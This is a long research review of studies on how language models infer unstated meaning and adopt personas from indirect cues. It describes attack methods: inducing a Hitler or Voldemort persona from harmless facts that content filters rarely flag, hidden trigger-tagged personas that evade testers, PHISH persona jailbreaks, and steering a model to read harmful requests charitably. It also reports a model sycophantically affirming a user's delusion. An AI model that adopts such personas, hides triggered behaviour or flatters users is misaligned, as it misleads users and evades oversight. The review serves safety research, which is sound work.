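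The most telling result for security came from adding hints to questions that asked the model to choose between a correct and an incorrect interpretation of a figurative sentence. Some hints explained why the correct interpretation was right, and others explained why the incorrect one was wrong. Both kinds of hint point to the same answer, and human accuracy differed by only one point between them. The models' accuracy fell by 20 points or more when the hint was about the incorrect interpretation. They seem to have favoured whichever option shared words with the hint, regardless of the hint's meaning.

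Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, kept the words the same and varied the situation. They wrote pairs of stories around remarks such as "It's nice outside". In one story, a husband says this to answer his wife's question about the weather. In the other, a wife says it to a husband who has spent the day on the sofa, and she means that they should go out. Claude 3 Opus did best of the 12 models, scoring 72% on multiple-choice questions and 65% when it had to explain the speaker's intention in its own words. No model matched people, and most did significantly worse on indirect remarks than on literal ones.

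Low scores on older tests may understate what models could infer. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, gave models a short summary of Grice's theory, with no hints about the particular questions, and told them to reason along those lines. The summary raised accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points over the better of two ordinary prompts. With it, GPT-4o outscored people on a 520-question test of irony, metaphor, indirect requests, white lies and broken conversational maxims. In larger models, just mentioning the theory by name added one to three points. These models evidently had some skill that they did not use until prompted.

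A model can also infer too much. When a waiter asks "Are you going to finish that?", the question is whether to clear the plate. From a hungry friend, it is probably a request for the rest of the food. From a nutritionist recording what patients eat, it may be just a question. A model that always inferred a request for food would do well on a test that included only the friend's context. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the wording of each question fixed and changing the context around it. It reports that many errors came from systematic over-commitment, meaning that models read more into a question than its context justified.

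The same study found that people writing test material tended to produce typical, safe contexts, while language models wrote more varied ones that spelled out the implied meaning too fully. This casts some doubt on tests such as the one about the gym, in which GPT-4o wrote the replies, because hints written by a model may be unusually easy to catch.

Models do worst when the usual verbal evidence is missing. *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (2026) tested dialogues in which one party responds only with non-verbal behaviour. Accuracy was up to 60 percentage points lower than with spoken replies, though examples in the input helped. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) combined dialogue with pictures, in English and Korean, and found that even state-of-the-art models did worse the more indirect the speaker was. Chatbot users don't communicate through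 gestures, so neither result carries over directly. But both suggest that models rely heavily on familiar verbal evidence, while the premise is about what they can infer from very little evidence.

### Keeping track of false beliefs

Studies of theory of mind have been more contentious. In a written version of the false-belief task, John puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and then someone moves the book to a basket. The story ends "John looks for the book in the", and the model should favour "box". If John stayed and watched, it should favour "basket".

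In 2023, Michal Kosinski argued in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that models were solving tasks like this without having been trained to. Tomer Ullman replied the same year by showing that models became unreliable when the stories were slightly altered. An alteration might, for example, replace an opaque container with a see-through one. The character can now see what is inside and has no false belief, but a model that has learned how such stories usually end will still give the usual answer.

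The dispute is about what a correct answer shows. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough to pass the classic task. The rule requires no idea of what a belief is. But people also use such rules, and a model that fails an altered story may have some understanding that it applies unreliably.

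Most early studies tested a few models whose makers disclosed little about them. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, therefore tested 41 open-weight models. They used 192 passages, made from 12 scenarios by varying whether the character saw the object being moved, how the last sentence was worded and which of the two places the story mentioned first. They measured the relative probability each model gave to the two places.

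Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, roughly what GPT-3 had achieved in earlier work, and people scored 82.7%. Accuracy rose with model size, by about 8 points for each tenfold increase. Once the researchers accounted for size, neither the amount of training text nor whether a model had instruction training had a significant effect. In the implicature findings, by contrast, the type of instruction training mattered a great deal. The largest models in the main analysis had about 32 billion weights, so the results are better evidence of the trend with size than of what the best available models can do.

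Trott and colleagues also found that a single word could shift the answer. Some passages ended "John thinks the book is in the", and others "John looks for the book in the". Both people and models leaned more towards the book's original place when the passage used "thinks", as if the word hinted that John was mistaken. The size of this effect in people was in the middle of the range for models, but no model responded nearly as strongly as people did to whether John had seen the book move.

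A likely reason is that "thinks" often accompanies mistaken beliefs in ordinary text, so a model can learn the association from word patterns. To infer what John saw, it has to track the scene and who was present. If user hints work the same way, models will detect telltale wording earlier and more reliably than hints that depend on tracking who knows what. The homework chatbot would detect the word "mark" more easily than it would infer that a real teacher wouldn't have asked what a denominator was.

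A newer model does not always score higher on theory-of-mind benchmarks. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 11,117 questions from nine of these benchmarks. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 71.6%, while GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, averaged 70.9%. Jev, a model that can only choose among listed options, had the highest average, at 73.2%.

Averages over old question sets are poor evidence for or against the premise that models infer unstated meaning better than before, so it would be rash to conclude from them that theory of mind has not improved in three years. The text-writing models returned only the label of an option, which may hide gains that come from reasoning at length. Many of the questions have also been public for years, and an older model could do well by recognising the pattern. On the benchmark with the most demanding chains of beliefs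 about beliefs, which offers 15 options per question, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 65% and GPT-3.5 scored 56%. But that benchmark had only 154 questions, so the difference could be chance.

### From answering questions to acting

Models can recognise that someone lacks a piece of information and still fail to use that knowledge, much as a person can know that a colleague hasn't heard about a cancelled meeting and forget to tell them. SimpleToM, one of the nine benchmarks, includes questions about what a character knows, how the character will behave and how to judge that behaviour. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 49.7% on it, no better than guessing between two options. That score is an average over all the kinds of question, so it doesn't show which kinds lowered it.

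The most direct comparison comes from Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. They gave models goals for what characters should believe, and let the models move people and objects between rooms to achieve them. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model could bring him into the kitchen, send him out and then move the machine to another room. Some goals concerned what one character believed about another's belief, and some combined several of these. For each of the 600 tasks, the researchers also wrote a version in which the model only read a story and answered questions about who believed what.

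GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the acting tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked in the middle, and two older and smaller Claude models came last. People's success varied less than any model's when the setting changed, for instance from a hospital to a wedding. All the models and the human participants were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones.

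For most of the capable models, acting was much harder than answering. When the goal was a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act. At that ratio, a model that answered 80% of the question sets correctly would achieve only about a third of the goals. GPT-5 did about equally well at answering and acting. Its result is some of the best evidence that newer models can use what they infer, although it was the only model Slater and colleagues tested that had closed the gap.

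Results from games against an opponent are more mixed. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk. The employer, a computer program, decides whether to inspect and adapts to what the player seems to expect. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points a round, and 27.8 when the researchers made it predict the employer's choice before each move. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 without this requirement. The last two scores did not differ significantly from people's.

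GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, which supports the idea that it already understood its opponent and needed prompting to use that understanding. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved with the same prompt, from 14.2 to 22.4 points, even though its predictions were significantly worse than chance. Some of the improvement may have come from playing less repetitively, since groups of players that changed their choice more often also tended to earn more. In a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, Sohail and colleagues found that GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its reasoning to increasingly sophisticated opponents and did better than people.

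*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cooperative game in which two copies of a model must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy has a profession and may or may not know the other's, but both always know who has been told what. For example, a baker and a chemist might see "bread", "molecule", "mixture" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "mixture", which suits both jobs. If only the baker knows, both should choose "molecule", because the chemist has no reason to think of baking. If neither knows, both should choose "house", which is unrelated to either job. Players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time.

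Gemini 3.1 Pro scored close to 100% in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models, which were smaller, scored 20% to 30% in the second. Usually the player who knew both professions failed to allow for the other's ignorance. When neither player knew anything about the other, most models failed almost completely unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction. Players kept choosing the word that matched their own profession, as though the other player knew what it was.

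Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead may be slightly inflated because it also wrote the scenarios, so the intended connections between words and professions may have been unusually obvious to it. The errors that Rocca and colleagues found in the weaker models are still directly relevant to the homework chatbot, because a model that confuses what it knows with what its partner knows could easily treat its own guess that the user is a teacher as something the user has told it.

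In all these tasks, the model either reads the relevant facts in its instructions or sees its opponent's moves after every round. Moore and colleagues tested models on a task where they must find out for themselves what someone wants. The model had to persuade a simple program, the target, to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The target answered questions truthfully, but it volunteered no information and ignored rhetoric. It would switch to the model's proposal if it learned two particular facts, but would choose a different one if it learned all the facts. The model therefore had to ask what the target knew and valued, then reveal the right facts and withhold the others.

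When the instructions listed the target's knowledge and values, OpenAI's o3 succeeded 65% of the time and people 22%. When they had to discover these themselves, o3 fell to 6%, no better than revealing facts at random, while people succeeded 29% of the time. o3 tended to reveal facts before it had learned enough about the target. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 on average against 6.1) and revealed more facts (5.3 against 2.5).

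Moore and colleagues read this as a sign that o3 lacks a causal model of other minds, but they also list alternative explanations, such as difficulty planning several steps ahead or dealing with a partner who reveals so little. o3 dates from April 2025, and GPT-5's success in arranging other characters' beliefs suggests that later models might do better.

Surprisingly, o3 was good at persuading people. When people played targets with assigned values, o3 succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 34% for human persuaders, even though it had to discover those values. It also outperformed human persuaders when targets had their own opinions, and the difference was significant when o3 knew something about those opinions beforehand. Moore and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can work without much insight into the listener. Similarly, a model could be sensitive to hints about a user without knowing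 well who the user is or what they want.

### What these tests leave out

Most of these tests are multiple choice, and the options hint at what the model should infer. To turn "Thirty of these to mark by Monday" into a test item, someone would write a question such as "Is the sender a teacher or a pupil?" A real chatbot gets no such question, and the hard part is noticing that the sender's role is worth considering. Koo and colleagues found that models scored lower when they had to explain intentions in their own words, which suggests that the options help. The gym test is one of the few others here that doesn't offer options.

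Most of the tests also have the model read about other people, such as Esther and Juan or John and his book, and report what one of them means or believes. Very few test whether the model can infer what its own user wants from it. Moore's persuasion game comes closest, but there the model finds out what the target wants in order to change the target's mind, whereas an assistant usually tries to find this out in order to help the user.

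Speakers in these tests are nearly always cooperative, and even the tests that involve deception seldom have a speaker deceive the model. Sato and colleagues included white lies, but one character told them to another. In the studies by Slater and Moore, the model does the misleading. In Sohail's game, the employer tries to outwit the model, but only through its moves, not by saying anything misleading. A model could therefore get full marks on all of these tests without having to consider whether the person it was talking to had planted a hint.

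The study of Jev includes the closest thing to a planted cue. Chung and colleagues took 249 questions that Jev had previously answered correctly and added a short reason to each option. On a second attempt, Jev got 96.4% right without reasons and 99.0% with a matching reason beside each option. Accuracy fell to 25.3% when the researchers swapped the reasons, putting the argument for the correct answer beside a wrong one and vice versa. Neutral text made almost no difference.

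This is a severe failure in the model with the highest average in the study. The added explanations had a similar effect on older models in PUB. But Jev only picks from lists, and the swapped reasons were plainly visible in the options, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that reads a long conversation. It does show that a model can score high at inferring what characters believe and still be very easy to mislead.

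The premise is therefore well supported for short written exchanges in which familiar wording or a sentence or two of context settles the meaning. GPT-3 performed close to chance on these, GPT-4 could match the average person, and small models now do fairly well after pretraining alone. There is also good evidence that a few leading models can reason about another party's beliefs and act accordingly when they are told the relevant facts. But the premise is mainly about inferring a user's unstated aim from one or two cues, and evidence on that is sparse. The closest studies found large failures, though none tested the strongest models of late 2026.

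That gap weakens the exposure argument less than its critics might expect, because an attacker does not need the model's inference to be correct. In the earlier worked example, a pupil needed half as many hints to steer a chatbot that read more into each one. The pupil would need just as few if the chatbot were over-reading the hints, as the models in *DRInQ* tended to do with questions, and the chatbot would be no better at telling teachers from pupils.

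## Cues about which character the model should play

Reading too much into hints is dangerous only if the model also acts on what it infers. The most direct test is to give a model hints about a character, without naming the character or asking the model to play it, and see whether the model starts behaving like that character in ways the hints didn't cover.

### A character built from harmless facts

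Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, ran this test with Adolf Hitler as the character. They filled the input with short questions and first-person answers about details such as a birthplace, daily habits and a taste in music. Every detail fitted Hitler, but each was harmless by itself and none concerned politics or ethics. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, instead used examples of bad behaviour to produce broad misalignment.

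One new question followed the facts. Five of these questions tested identity, such as the model's name, its mother's name and its year of birth. Five others tested alignment and were unrelated to the facts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. The researchers asked each question 20 times for each number of facts. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the alignment answers from 0 to 100.

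Llama 3.3 70B gave Hitler's identity half the time after about six facts that indirectly hinted at him, and nearly always after fifteen. The rise fitted the S-curve that Bigelow and colleagues found with examples that openly showed the persona's attitudes, so indirect hints seem to add up in much the same way as open ones.

Alignment fell as the new identity took hold. The post gives several figures for the fall, which refer to different questions and numbers of facts:

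| Questions | Facts in the input | Alignment score without facts | Alignment score with facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five main questions | About 5 to 10 | 92 | 53 |
| Five main questions | 32 | 92 | 20 to 30 |
| Broader set of 38 questions | Not stated in the text | 91 | 74 |
| Questions in the broader set written to reveal misalignment | Not stated in the text | 91 | 68 |

An earlier draft by Berczi and colleagues reports the fall to 53 at about ten facts. The post compares the 53 directly with the 74 for the broader set, which suggests that both figures are based on a similar number of facts.

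The five main questions invite opinions, so a character can easily show in the answers. The broader set also covers daily life, science and ethics, and AI and society, and a Hitler persona made little difference to many of those answers. The fall to 53 therefore exaggerates how much the model changed overall. A low score also means the model voiced repugnant views, not that it helped a user do something harmful.

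Other models were more resistant. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Qwen3-Next 80B changed more slowly than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant of the three open models.

GPT-4.1 was more susceptible than Llama, a reversal of their earlier order, when the character was the Terminator, the film robot that is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. When the question mentioned 1984, Llama gave evil answers about 30% of the time with 32 examples in the input. GPT-4.1 did so about 44% of the time after a single example, and eventually 70% to 79% of the time. When the question mentioned 1995, both models gave evil answers only 2% to 8% of the time. Berczi and colleagues suggest that susceptibility depends on how strongly a model's training text represents the character. In the earlier equation, each persona has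 its own prior odds, so a model that resists one character may still readily adopt another.

Three other datasets, containing old German names for cities, Israeli dishes and archaic names for birds, produced essentially no change of persona with up to 90 examples of each. Facts about American presidents had a partial effect, with 40% to 60% of responses related to the president after 32 facts.

A follow-up paper by Kim, Berczi and Ududec (2026) extended the experiment to nine personas and thirteen models. Adoption of the new identity passed 50% within three to ten facts. Models fully adopted harmless characters with almost no misalignment, but when given harmful ones, they voiced those characters' views on unrelated questions at rates of up to 80%. Misbehavior therefore depends on which character the model infers, not simply on whether it departs from the usual assistant.

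Kim and colleagues also ran the inputs through content filters. The filters flagged 3% of the inputs that built up a character from facts, compared with 24% to 33% of those that gave an equivalent instruction directly. A filter that looks for objectionable statements is unlikely to flag a list of harmless ones. This partly supports the premise that safeguards lag behind inference, though it concerns input filters rather than the model's own training.

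An attacker could also make the persona hard to discover by tying it to a formatting tag. Berczi and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of tagged facts about Hitler and untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model answered as Hitler nearly every time a question carried the tag, and behaved more normally when it didn't. Moving the tags to the ordinary answers reversed the pattern. A tester who saw only untagged questions and answers could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

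### Role-play or a changed disposition?

A reader who tried to repeat the experiment found that Llama often commented on what was happening instead of adopting Hitler's persona. In one reply, it said the user seemed to be "trying to piece together a profile or biography of a person". In another, it inferred from the details that the person probably held traditional views on gender roles, then gave a neutral answer. The reader suspected that the model was following an implied instruction to play a role rather than choosing a new persona itself.

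The reader had put all the facts into a single user message, which may have made them look like a document to analyse. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same behaviour, in which the models infer that the user wants them to adopt a persona and try to identify it from the examples. They did not rely on the difference in format, and accepted that persona induction through the input is "largely role-play".

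This makes the experiment better evidence about inferred intent. Nobody told the model to play a character, so if the reply is right, the model inferred that the user wanted one, inferred which one, and then answered unrelated questions accordingly. The second premise of the exposure argument requires this behavior. If the facts had merely made certain words more likely, the result would have been much weaker evidence about how the model responds to what a user wants.

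The same reply weakens any claim that the facts gave the model a new, lasting disposition. A model that plays Hitler because the user seems to want it may have the same tendency to satisfy users as before. It may behave like Hitler across many requests while the facts remain in the input, and in that limited sense it has a disposition. But its weights have not changed, so a new conversation without the facts starts with the usual assistant.

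Berczi and colleagues argued that role-play is still a way of selecting a persona. They reported early signs of a mixture, with some answers showing that the model was aware of imitating someone and others not showing this. They admitted that they had no clear account of where playing a character ends and having its traits begins.

Evidence from models' internal activity mostly supports the role-play interpretation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used similar biographical facts to induce 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. It compared false statements that each character would have believed, such as that the "luminiferous aether" carries light, with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, scored how far the model represented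 each statement as true.

The model spoke in character but still mostly represented the facts as they are understood today. With 32 biographical facts in the input, the character's false beliefs scored higher on the probe than other falsehoods, but the gap was only about half as large as with a detailed instruction to be the character (0.46 against 0.86). In both cases, those beliefs still scored below the range for true statements.

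When someone challenged a false belief that suited the character, even a Llama model trained on 300 in-character answers defended it only 14% of the time. The model often retracted the claim while still speaking as the character. A method designed to instil a character more deeply raised the figure to 62%.

Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. The misaligned Llama model defended false claims 56% of the time. Its truth scores for historical falsehoods, such as denials of atrocities, rose by 0.28 on a scale where 0 was typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. The rise was 0.05 for the character trained on 300 answers. Training can therefore change more than the role a model plays, but biographical facts in the input don't seem to. However, the probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather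 than to whether the model believes it.

None of this makes role-play safe. A user who receives dangerous advice from a model in character has still received it. The practical question is how much of the model's behaviour the role controls, and Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Personascope*, set out to measure this. They scored how completely a model identified as a persona, and separately how far its behaviour drifted towards harm, both from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, gave these results:

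| How the researchers induced the persona | Depth of identity | Drift towards harm |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the input | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Training with a trigger tag, tag present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Training without a tag | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Short instruction to be the character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples refused, while the other three gave advice. Inferring the character therefore changed how GPT-4.1 introduced itself, but very little about what it would help with.

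Varying the instruction provides further evidence about the expectations GPT-4.1 infers. An instruction that gave only the character's name produced an identity score of 0.85 but a drift score of 0.18. When the instruction also asked for replies in character, drift rose to between 0.56 and 0.66, depending on the wording. GPT-4.1 had already adopted the identity when given only the name, but it lacked a clear sign that the user wanted the character's *values* in the answers.

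Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed when given examples. Even with the direct instruction, its identity score was 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama. When asked who it was, it seldom refused to answer, but tended to answer as the usual assistant. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character training is the likely reason. Haiku can presumably identify a famous villain from 32 facts about as well as the other two models can. If so, a developer can make a model less likely to adopt a character it has inferred, without making it worse at inference.

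The Personascope scores come from small samples and depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In one test, a trained model described itself as a subordinate of its character 80% of the time when asked a leading question, but never when asked an open one. The main scores use the stricter, open questions, and a second judge gave nearly the same scores for the four versions of Voldemort. A control persona, Marie Curie, reached a deep identity with no drift towards harm.

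### The same facts as training data

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless details that matched Hitler's biography, changing the model's weights by training it further on this small dataset. The model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. They use the term "weird generalization" for cases where narrow training changes behaviour far outside the subject of the training.

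In one experiment, a model trained on 208 examples of archaic bird names behaved as though it were living in the nineteenth century. It said that the United States had 38 states and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Training on old German city names made the model behave as though it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s, and training on Israeli dishes made it give partisan answers to political questions.

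Betley and colleagues explain the bird result in Bayesian terms. A nineteenth-century speaker is far more likely than a modern assistant to give only archaic names. A persona that was old-fashioned about birds and modern about everything else would fit the bird data equally well. But the text GPT-4.1 learned from includes many nineteenth-century people and probably nobody who is old-fashioned only about birds, so the broader persona has a higher prior probability.

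That explanation doesn't account for why the same kind of data had no effect when Berczi and colleagues put it in the input. They suggest that in-context induction needs a coherent character that is well represented in the training text, but the fine-tuned model evidently had a broad nineteenth-century persona to draw on. The role-play account offers another explanation, which is that the model may infer from first-person answers about a birthplace and a mother that the user wants a character, but infer from a list of old bird names only that the user wants old bird names. This remains a conjecture, because the number of examples also differed and fine-tuning went through its 208 examples three times.

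Fine-tuning also produced a persona that was harder to remove. Berczi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then filled the input with answers typical of an ordinary AI assistant. After two passes through the training data, the model identified itself as Hitler 71% of the time, and the ordinary answers restored 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, it did so 99% of the time, and the ordinary answers restored only 14%.

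Counterexamples could backfire. In a model trained to adopt Hitler's persona only when it saw a tag, ordinary answers with the tag cut the rate at which it identified as Hitler from 60% to zero, but ordinary answers without the tag raised that rate to 72%. Berczi and colleagues think the model kept separate estimates for tagged and untagged conversations, so ordinary answers without the tag were evidence only that untagged conversations were normal, which made the tag seem more significant.

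When a model is fine-tuned to adopt a persona, how often it shows that persona on questions like those in its training often predicts how often it does so on unrelated ones, according to *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026). After a standard transformation of the percentages, the two rates lie close to a straight line. For unsafe personas, the line was steeper when training changed only early layers of the network than when it changed later layers.

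### A persona in yes-or-no answers

In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Radmard (2025) tested whether a model could pick up a persona from cues that, unlike biographical facts, would mean nothing to a person. The test used deliberately absurd yes-or-no questions, such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?"

The experiment had two stages. In the first, a model was prompted to behave well or to misbehave in one particular way, such as giving dangerous medical, financial or sports advice. It answered questions on that subject and then the absurd ones, and Radmard recorded how strongly it favoured yes or no. These preferences differed enough between personas to reveal a good deal about which one the model had been prompted to adopt.

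In the second stage, Radmard chose the absurd questions that best separated the two personas and paired each with the answer one persona favoured more than the other did. A fresh copy of the model then read a list of these pairs, with no mention of the original persona, and answered questions about safety. Answers from a badly behaved persona usually moved the fresh copy towards unsafe advice. With Mistral Small 24B, the effect appeared across subjects and was largest for sports advice.

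Only the answers differed between the two conditions, so the information about the persona must have come from the pattern of yes and no. The abstract of *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* attributes this to a drive for self-consistency, in which a model continues in whatever character its earlier answers imply. The mechanism differs from that in the Hitler experiment. Answers about teaspoons contain no recognisable request to play a character, so the model was probably not acting on a guess about what a user wanted.

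The experiment makes the effect look stronger than it would be in practice. Radmard selected the most informative questions rather than random ones, using probabilities that an ordinary chatbot user never sees. The test also measured how much probability the model assigned to prewritten unsafe answers compared with safe ones, relative to the same comparison after random yes-or-no answers. That measure can shift somewhat without changing the advice the model gives, so the model did not have to give dangerous advice to show an effect.

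The direction of the effect was not reliable either. When Radmard removed the persona prompt before collecting the yes-or-no answers but left the dangerous advice in place, the effect on Mistral reversed, possibly because the unexplained bad advice shifted the model into a defensive persona, which its answers then transmitted instead. With Llama 3.1 8B, only the answers collected after medical advice reliably affected every subject, and financial advice hardly changed with any of the answers. The attack is of little use to someone who cannot predict whether the cues will make a model worse or better.

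### Steering a persona through the conversation

The developer of a deployed product usually chooses the model's persona. A homework chatbot, for example, might be told to be patient and agreeable. In *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone could reverse such a persona by adding text to the conversation, without changing the developer's instructions. Their method, PHISH, adds question-and-answer material that implies the opposite personality without explicitly telling the model to change.

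The researchers gave eight models personality questionnaires before and after the attack. They measured success as the share of the largest possible change in the intended direction, so 100% would mean every targeted trait had moved from one end of its scale to the other. On one standard questionnaire, success ranged from 45% for a model built for role-playing to 90% for GPT-4o and 96% for DeepSeek-V3. Filling the input with unrelated text achieved less than 7%.

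The cues had to be fairly obvious. Suggestive metaphors and adjectives alone produced a change below 5% in three of the eight models and never more than 35%. In a separate test on four models, replacing the opposing answers with random ones reduced success to between 10% and 40%, and material about a related trait achieved 10% at most. More rounds of material moved the targeted trait further. These models clearly acted on accumulated evidence about their character, but the results give little reason to think a few faint hints are enough.

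A model that describes itself as disagreeable won't necessarily treat a pupil badly. Sandhan and colleagues tested four models in tutoring, mental health support and customer service scenarios. The attack's success rate reached only about 30%, and only on the more vulnerable models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Human judges and GPT-5 largely agreed on these scores. The questionnaire scores were much higher, perhaps partly because the attack and the questionnaire both consist of questions about personality.

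Sandhan and colleagues say that PHISH is more than ordinary in-context learning, because unrelated text and metaphors did not produce the same change. But neither alternative contained worked answers for the model to imitate, so the comparison can't show whether they are right. They themselves suggest that PHISH exploits mechanisms similar to those of in-context learning.

Three defences were only partly effective. Adding examples of the original persona slowed the change but did not stop it. A warning about manipulation worked at first but failed once there was enough hostile material, and paraphrasing the input sometimes preserved the attacker's meaning. The attack lowered the models' scores on reasoning tests by only 1 to 6 percentage points, so a developer monitoring their general competence would probably not notice it.

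### Drift away from the Assistant

Models can also leave their default persona without anyone trying to make them. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B while each played 275 roles. They subtracted the average activity across these roles from the activity of the default Assistant. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how Assistant-like a model is at each point in a conversation.

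Other models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with coding and writing kept the tested models close to the Assistant character. Conversations that resembled therapy, or were about whether AI has an inner life, moved them steadily away from it. The models were most likely to drift when a user disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed them to reflect on their own nature, or asked them to write in a particular voice.

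In one conversation, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was waking up, and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." The user had not asked Qwen to change character, but the messages made clear what kind of companion the user hoped for, and Qwen gradually became that companion. Lu and colleagues describe this behaviour as sycophantic.

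A statistical analysis of the messages supports the idea that these shifts do not last. The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but little of how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Drift seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position, although that message also reflects the conversation before it. In one example, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of illegal financial information. A series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards the Assistant, and it then refused a harmful request about half the time.

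Distance from the Assistant makes harmful answers more likely but does not guarantee them. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that harmless characters can replace the Assistant completely with almost no misalignment.

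Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, stops the model from moving too far along the axis. Let h be the model's activity at one layer of the network, v the direction of the Assistant and τ the lowest value allowed along it. At each step, the method replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how Assistant-like the activity is. If this value is already above τ, nothing changes. If it is lower, the formula raises it to τ and leaves the rest of the activity alone. The best settings applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ close to the Assistant's typical value.

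When jailbreaks assigned a harmful persona, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. Capped models could still take on roles. Qwen kept playing the financial broker but refused the user's requests or suggested legal alternatives. In a replay of the conversation about AI consciousness, it no longer encouraged the delusion.

Capping needs access to a model's internal activity, so a company that builds on someone else's model usually can't use it. Lu and colleagues tested it only on Qwen and Llama, which are not frontier models and did not use extended reasoning, and most of the users in the conversations were simulated. Capping also wouldn't help the homework chatbot that mistakes a pupil for a teacher. The chatbot is wrong about who the user is, but writing an answer key for a teacher is what a helpful Assistant should do.

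## Cues about who is speaking

A model that stays in its Assistant role can still be wrong about the user. The homework chatbot can't see who is typing and usually can't check a claim such as "I'm a teacher". Two premises of the exposure argument apply here. A model's guess about the user changes what it will do, and an attacker can easily supply the evidence for that guess.

### Changing who the model thinks is asking

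Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, in *Who's asking?* (2024), gave 100 requests for harmful content, on subjects such as identity theft and misinformation, to the safety-trained chat model Llama 2 13B, and varied the kind of person the user seemed to be. Llama 2 refused all of the original requests, so they used versions that another model had reworded to sound less blatant. With no information about the user, Llama 2 answered 39% of the reworded requests, or at least showed willingness to.

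The researchers changed who the user appeared to be in two ways. First, they put about 100 first-person statements before the request, such as "I value intellectual integrity" for a curious user. Second, they steered the model's internal activity. To find a direction for selfishness, for example, they had the model process yes-or-no questions about whether the user was selfish, and averaged the difference in its activity between the two answers. They then added or subtracted this direction at layer 13 of the model's 40.

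The statements were of little use to an attacker. Most of the antisocial self-descriptions made the model answer less often, and of the four admirable ones, only curiosity significantly increased its answers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model discounted users' self-praise. But the statements also made it refuse harmless requests more often, so a hundred odd sentences about the user may have made it more cautious overall.

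Steering was more effective. Subtracting the selfishness direction raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 39% to 52%, while subtracting a refusal direction raised it only to about 42%.

To find out why, the researchers inserted the steered activity into a separate prompt that had the model explain the motive behind each request. When they had steered it towards seeing the user as unselfish, the model gave innocent explanations. For example, it described a request for misinformation about a current event as an attempt to write a "fictional study" that would teach readers to think critically. It also became more likely to call the user's motives "good" rather than "bad". Llama 2 seems to have interpreted the same requests more charitably when steered this way, though the steering may also have made its descriptions more benign in general.

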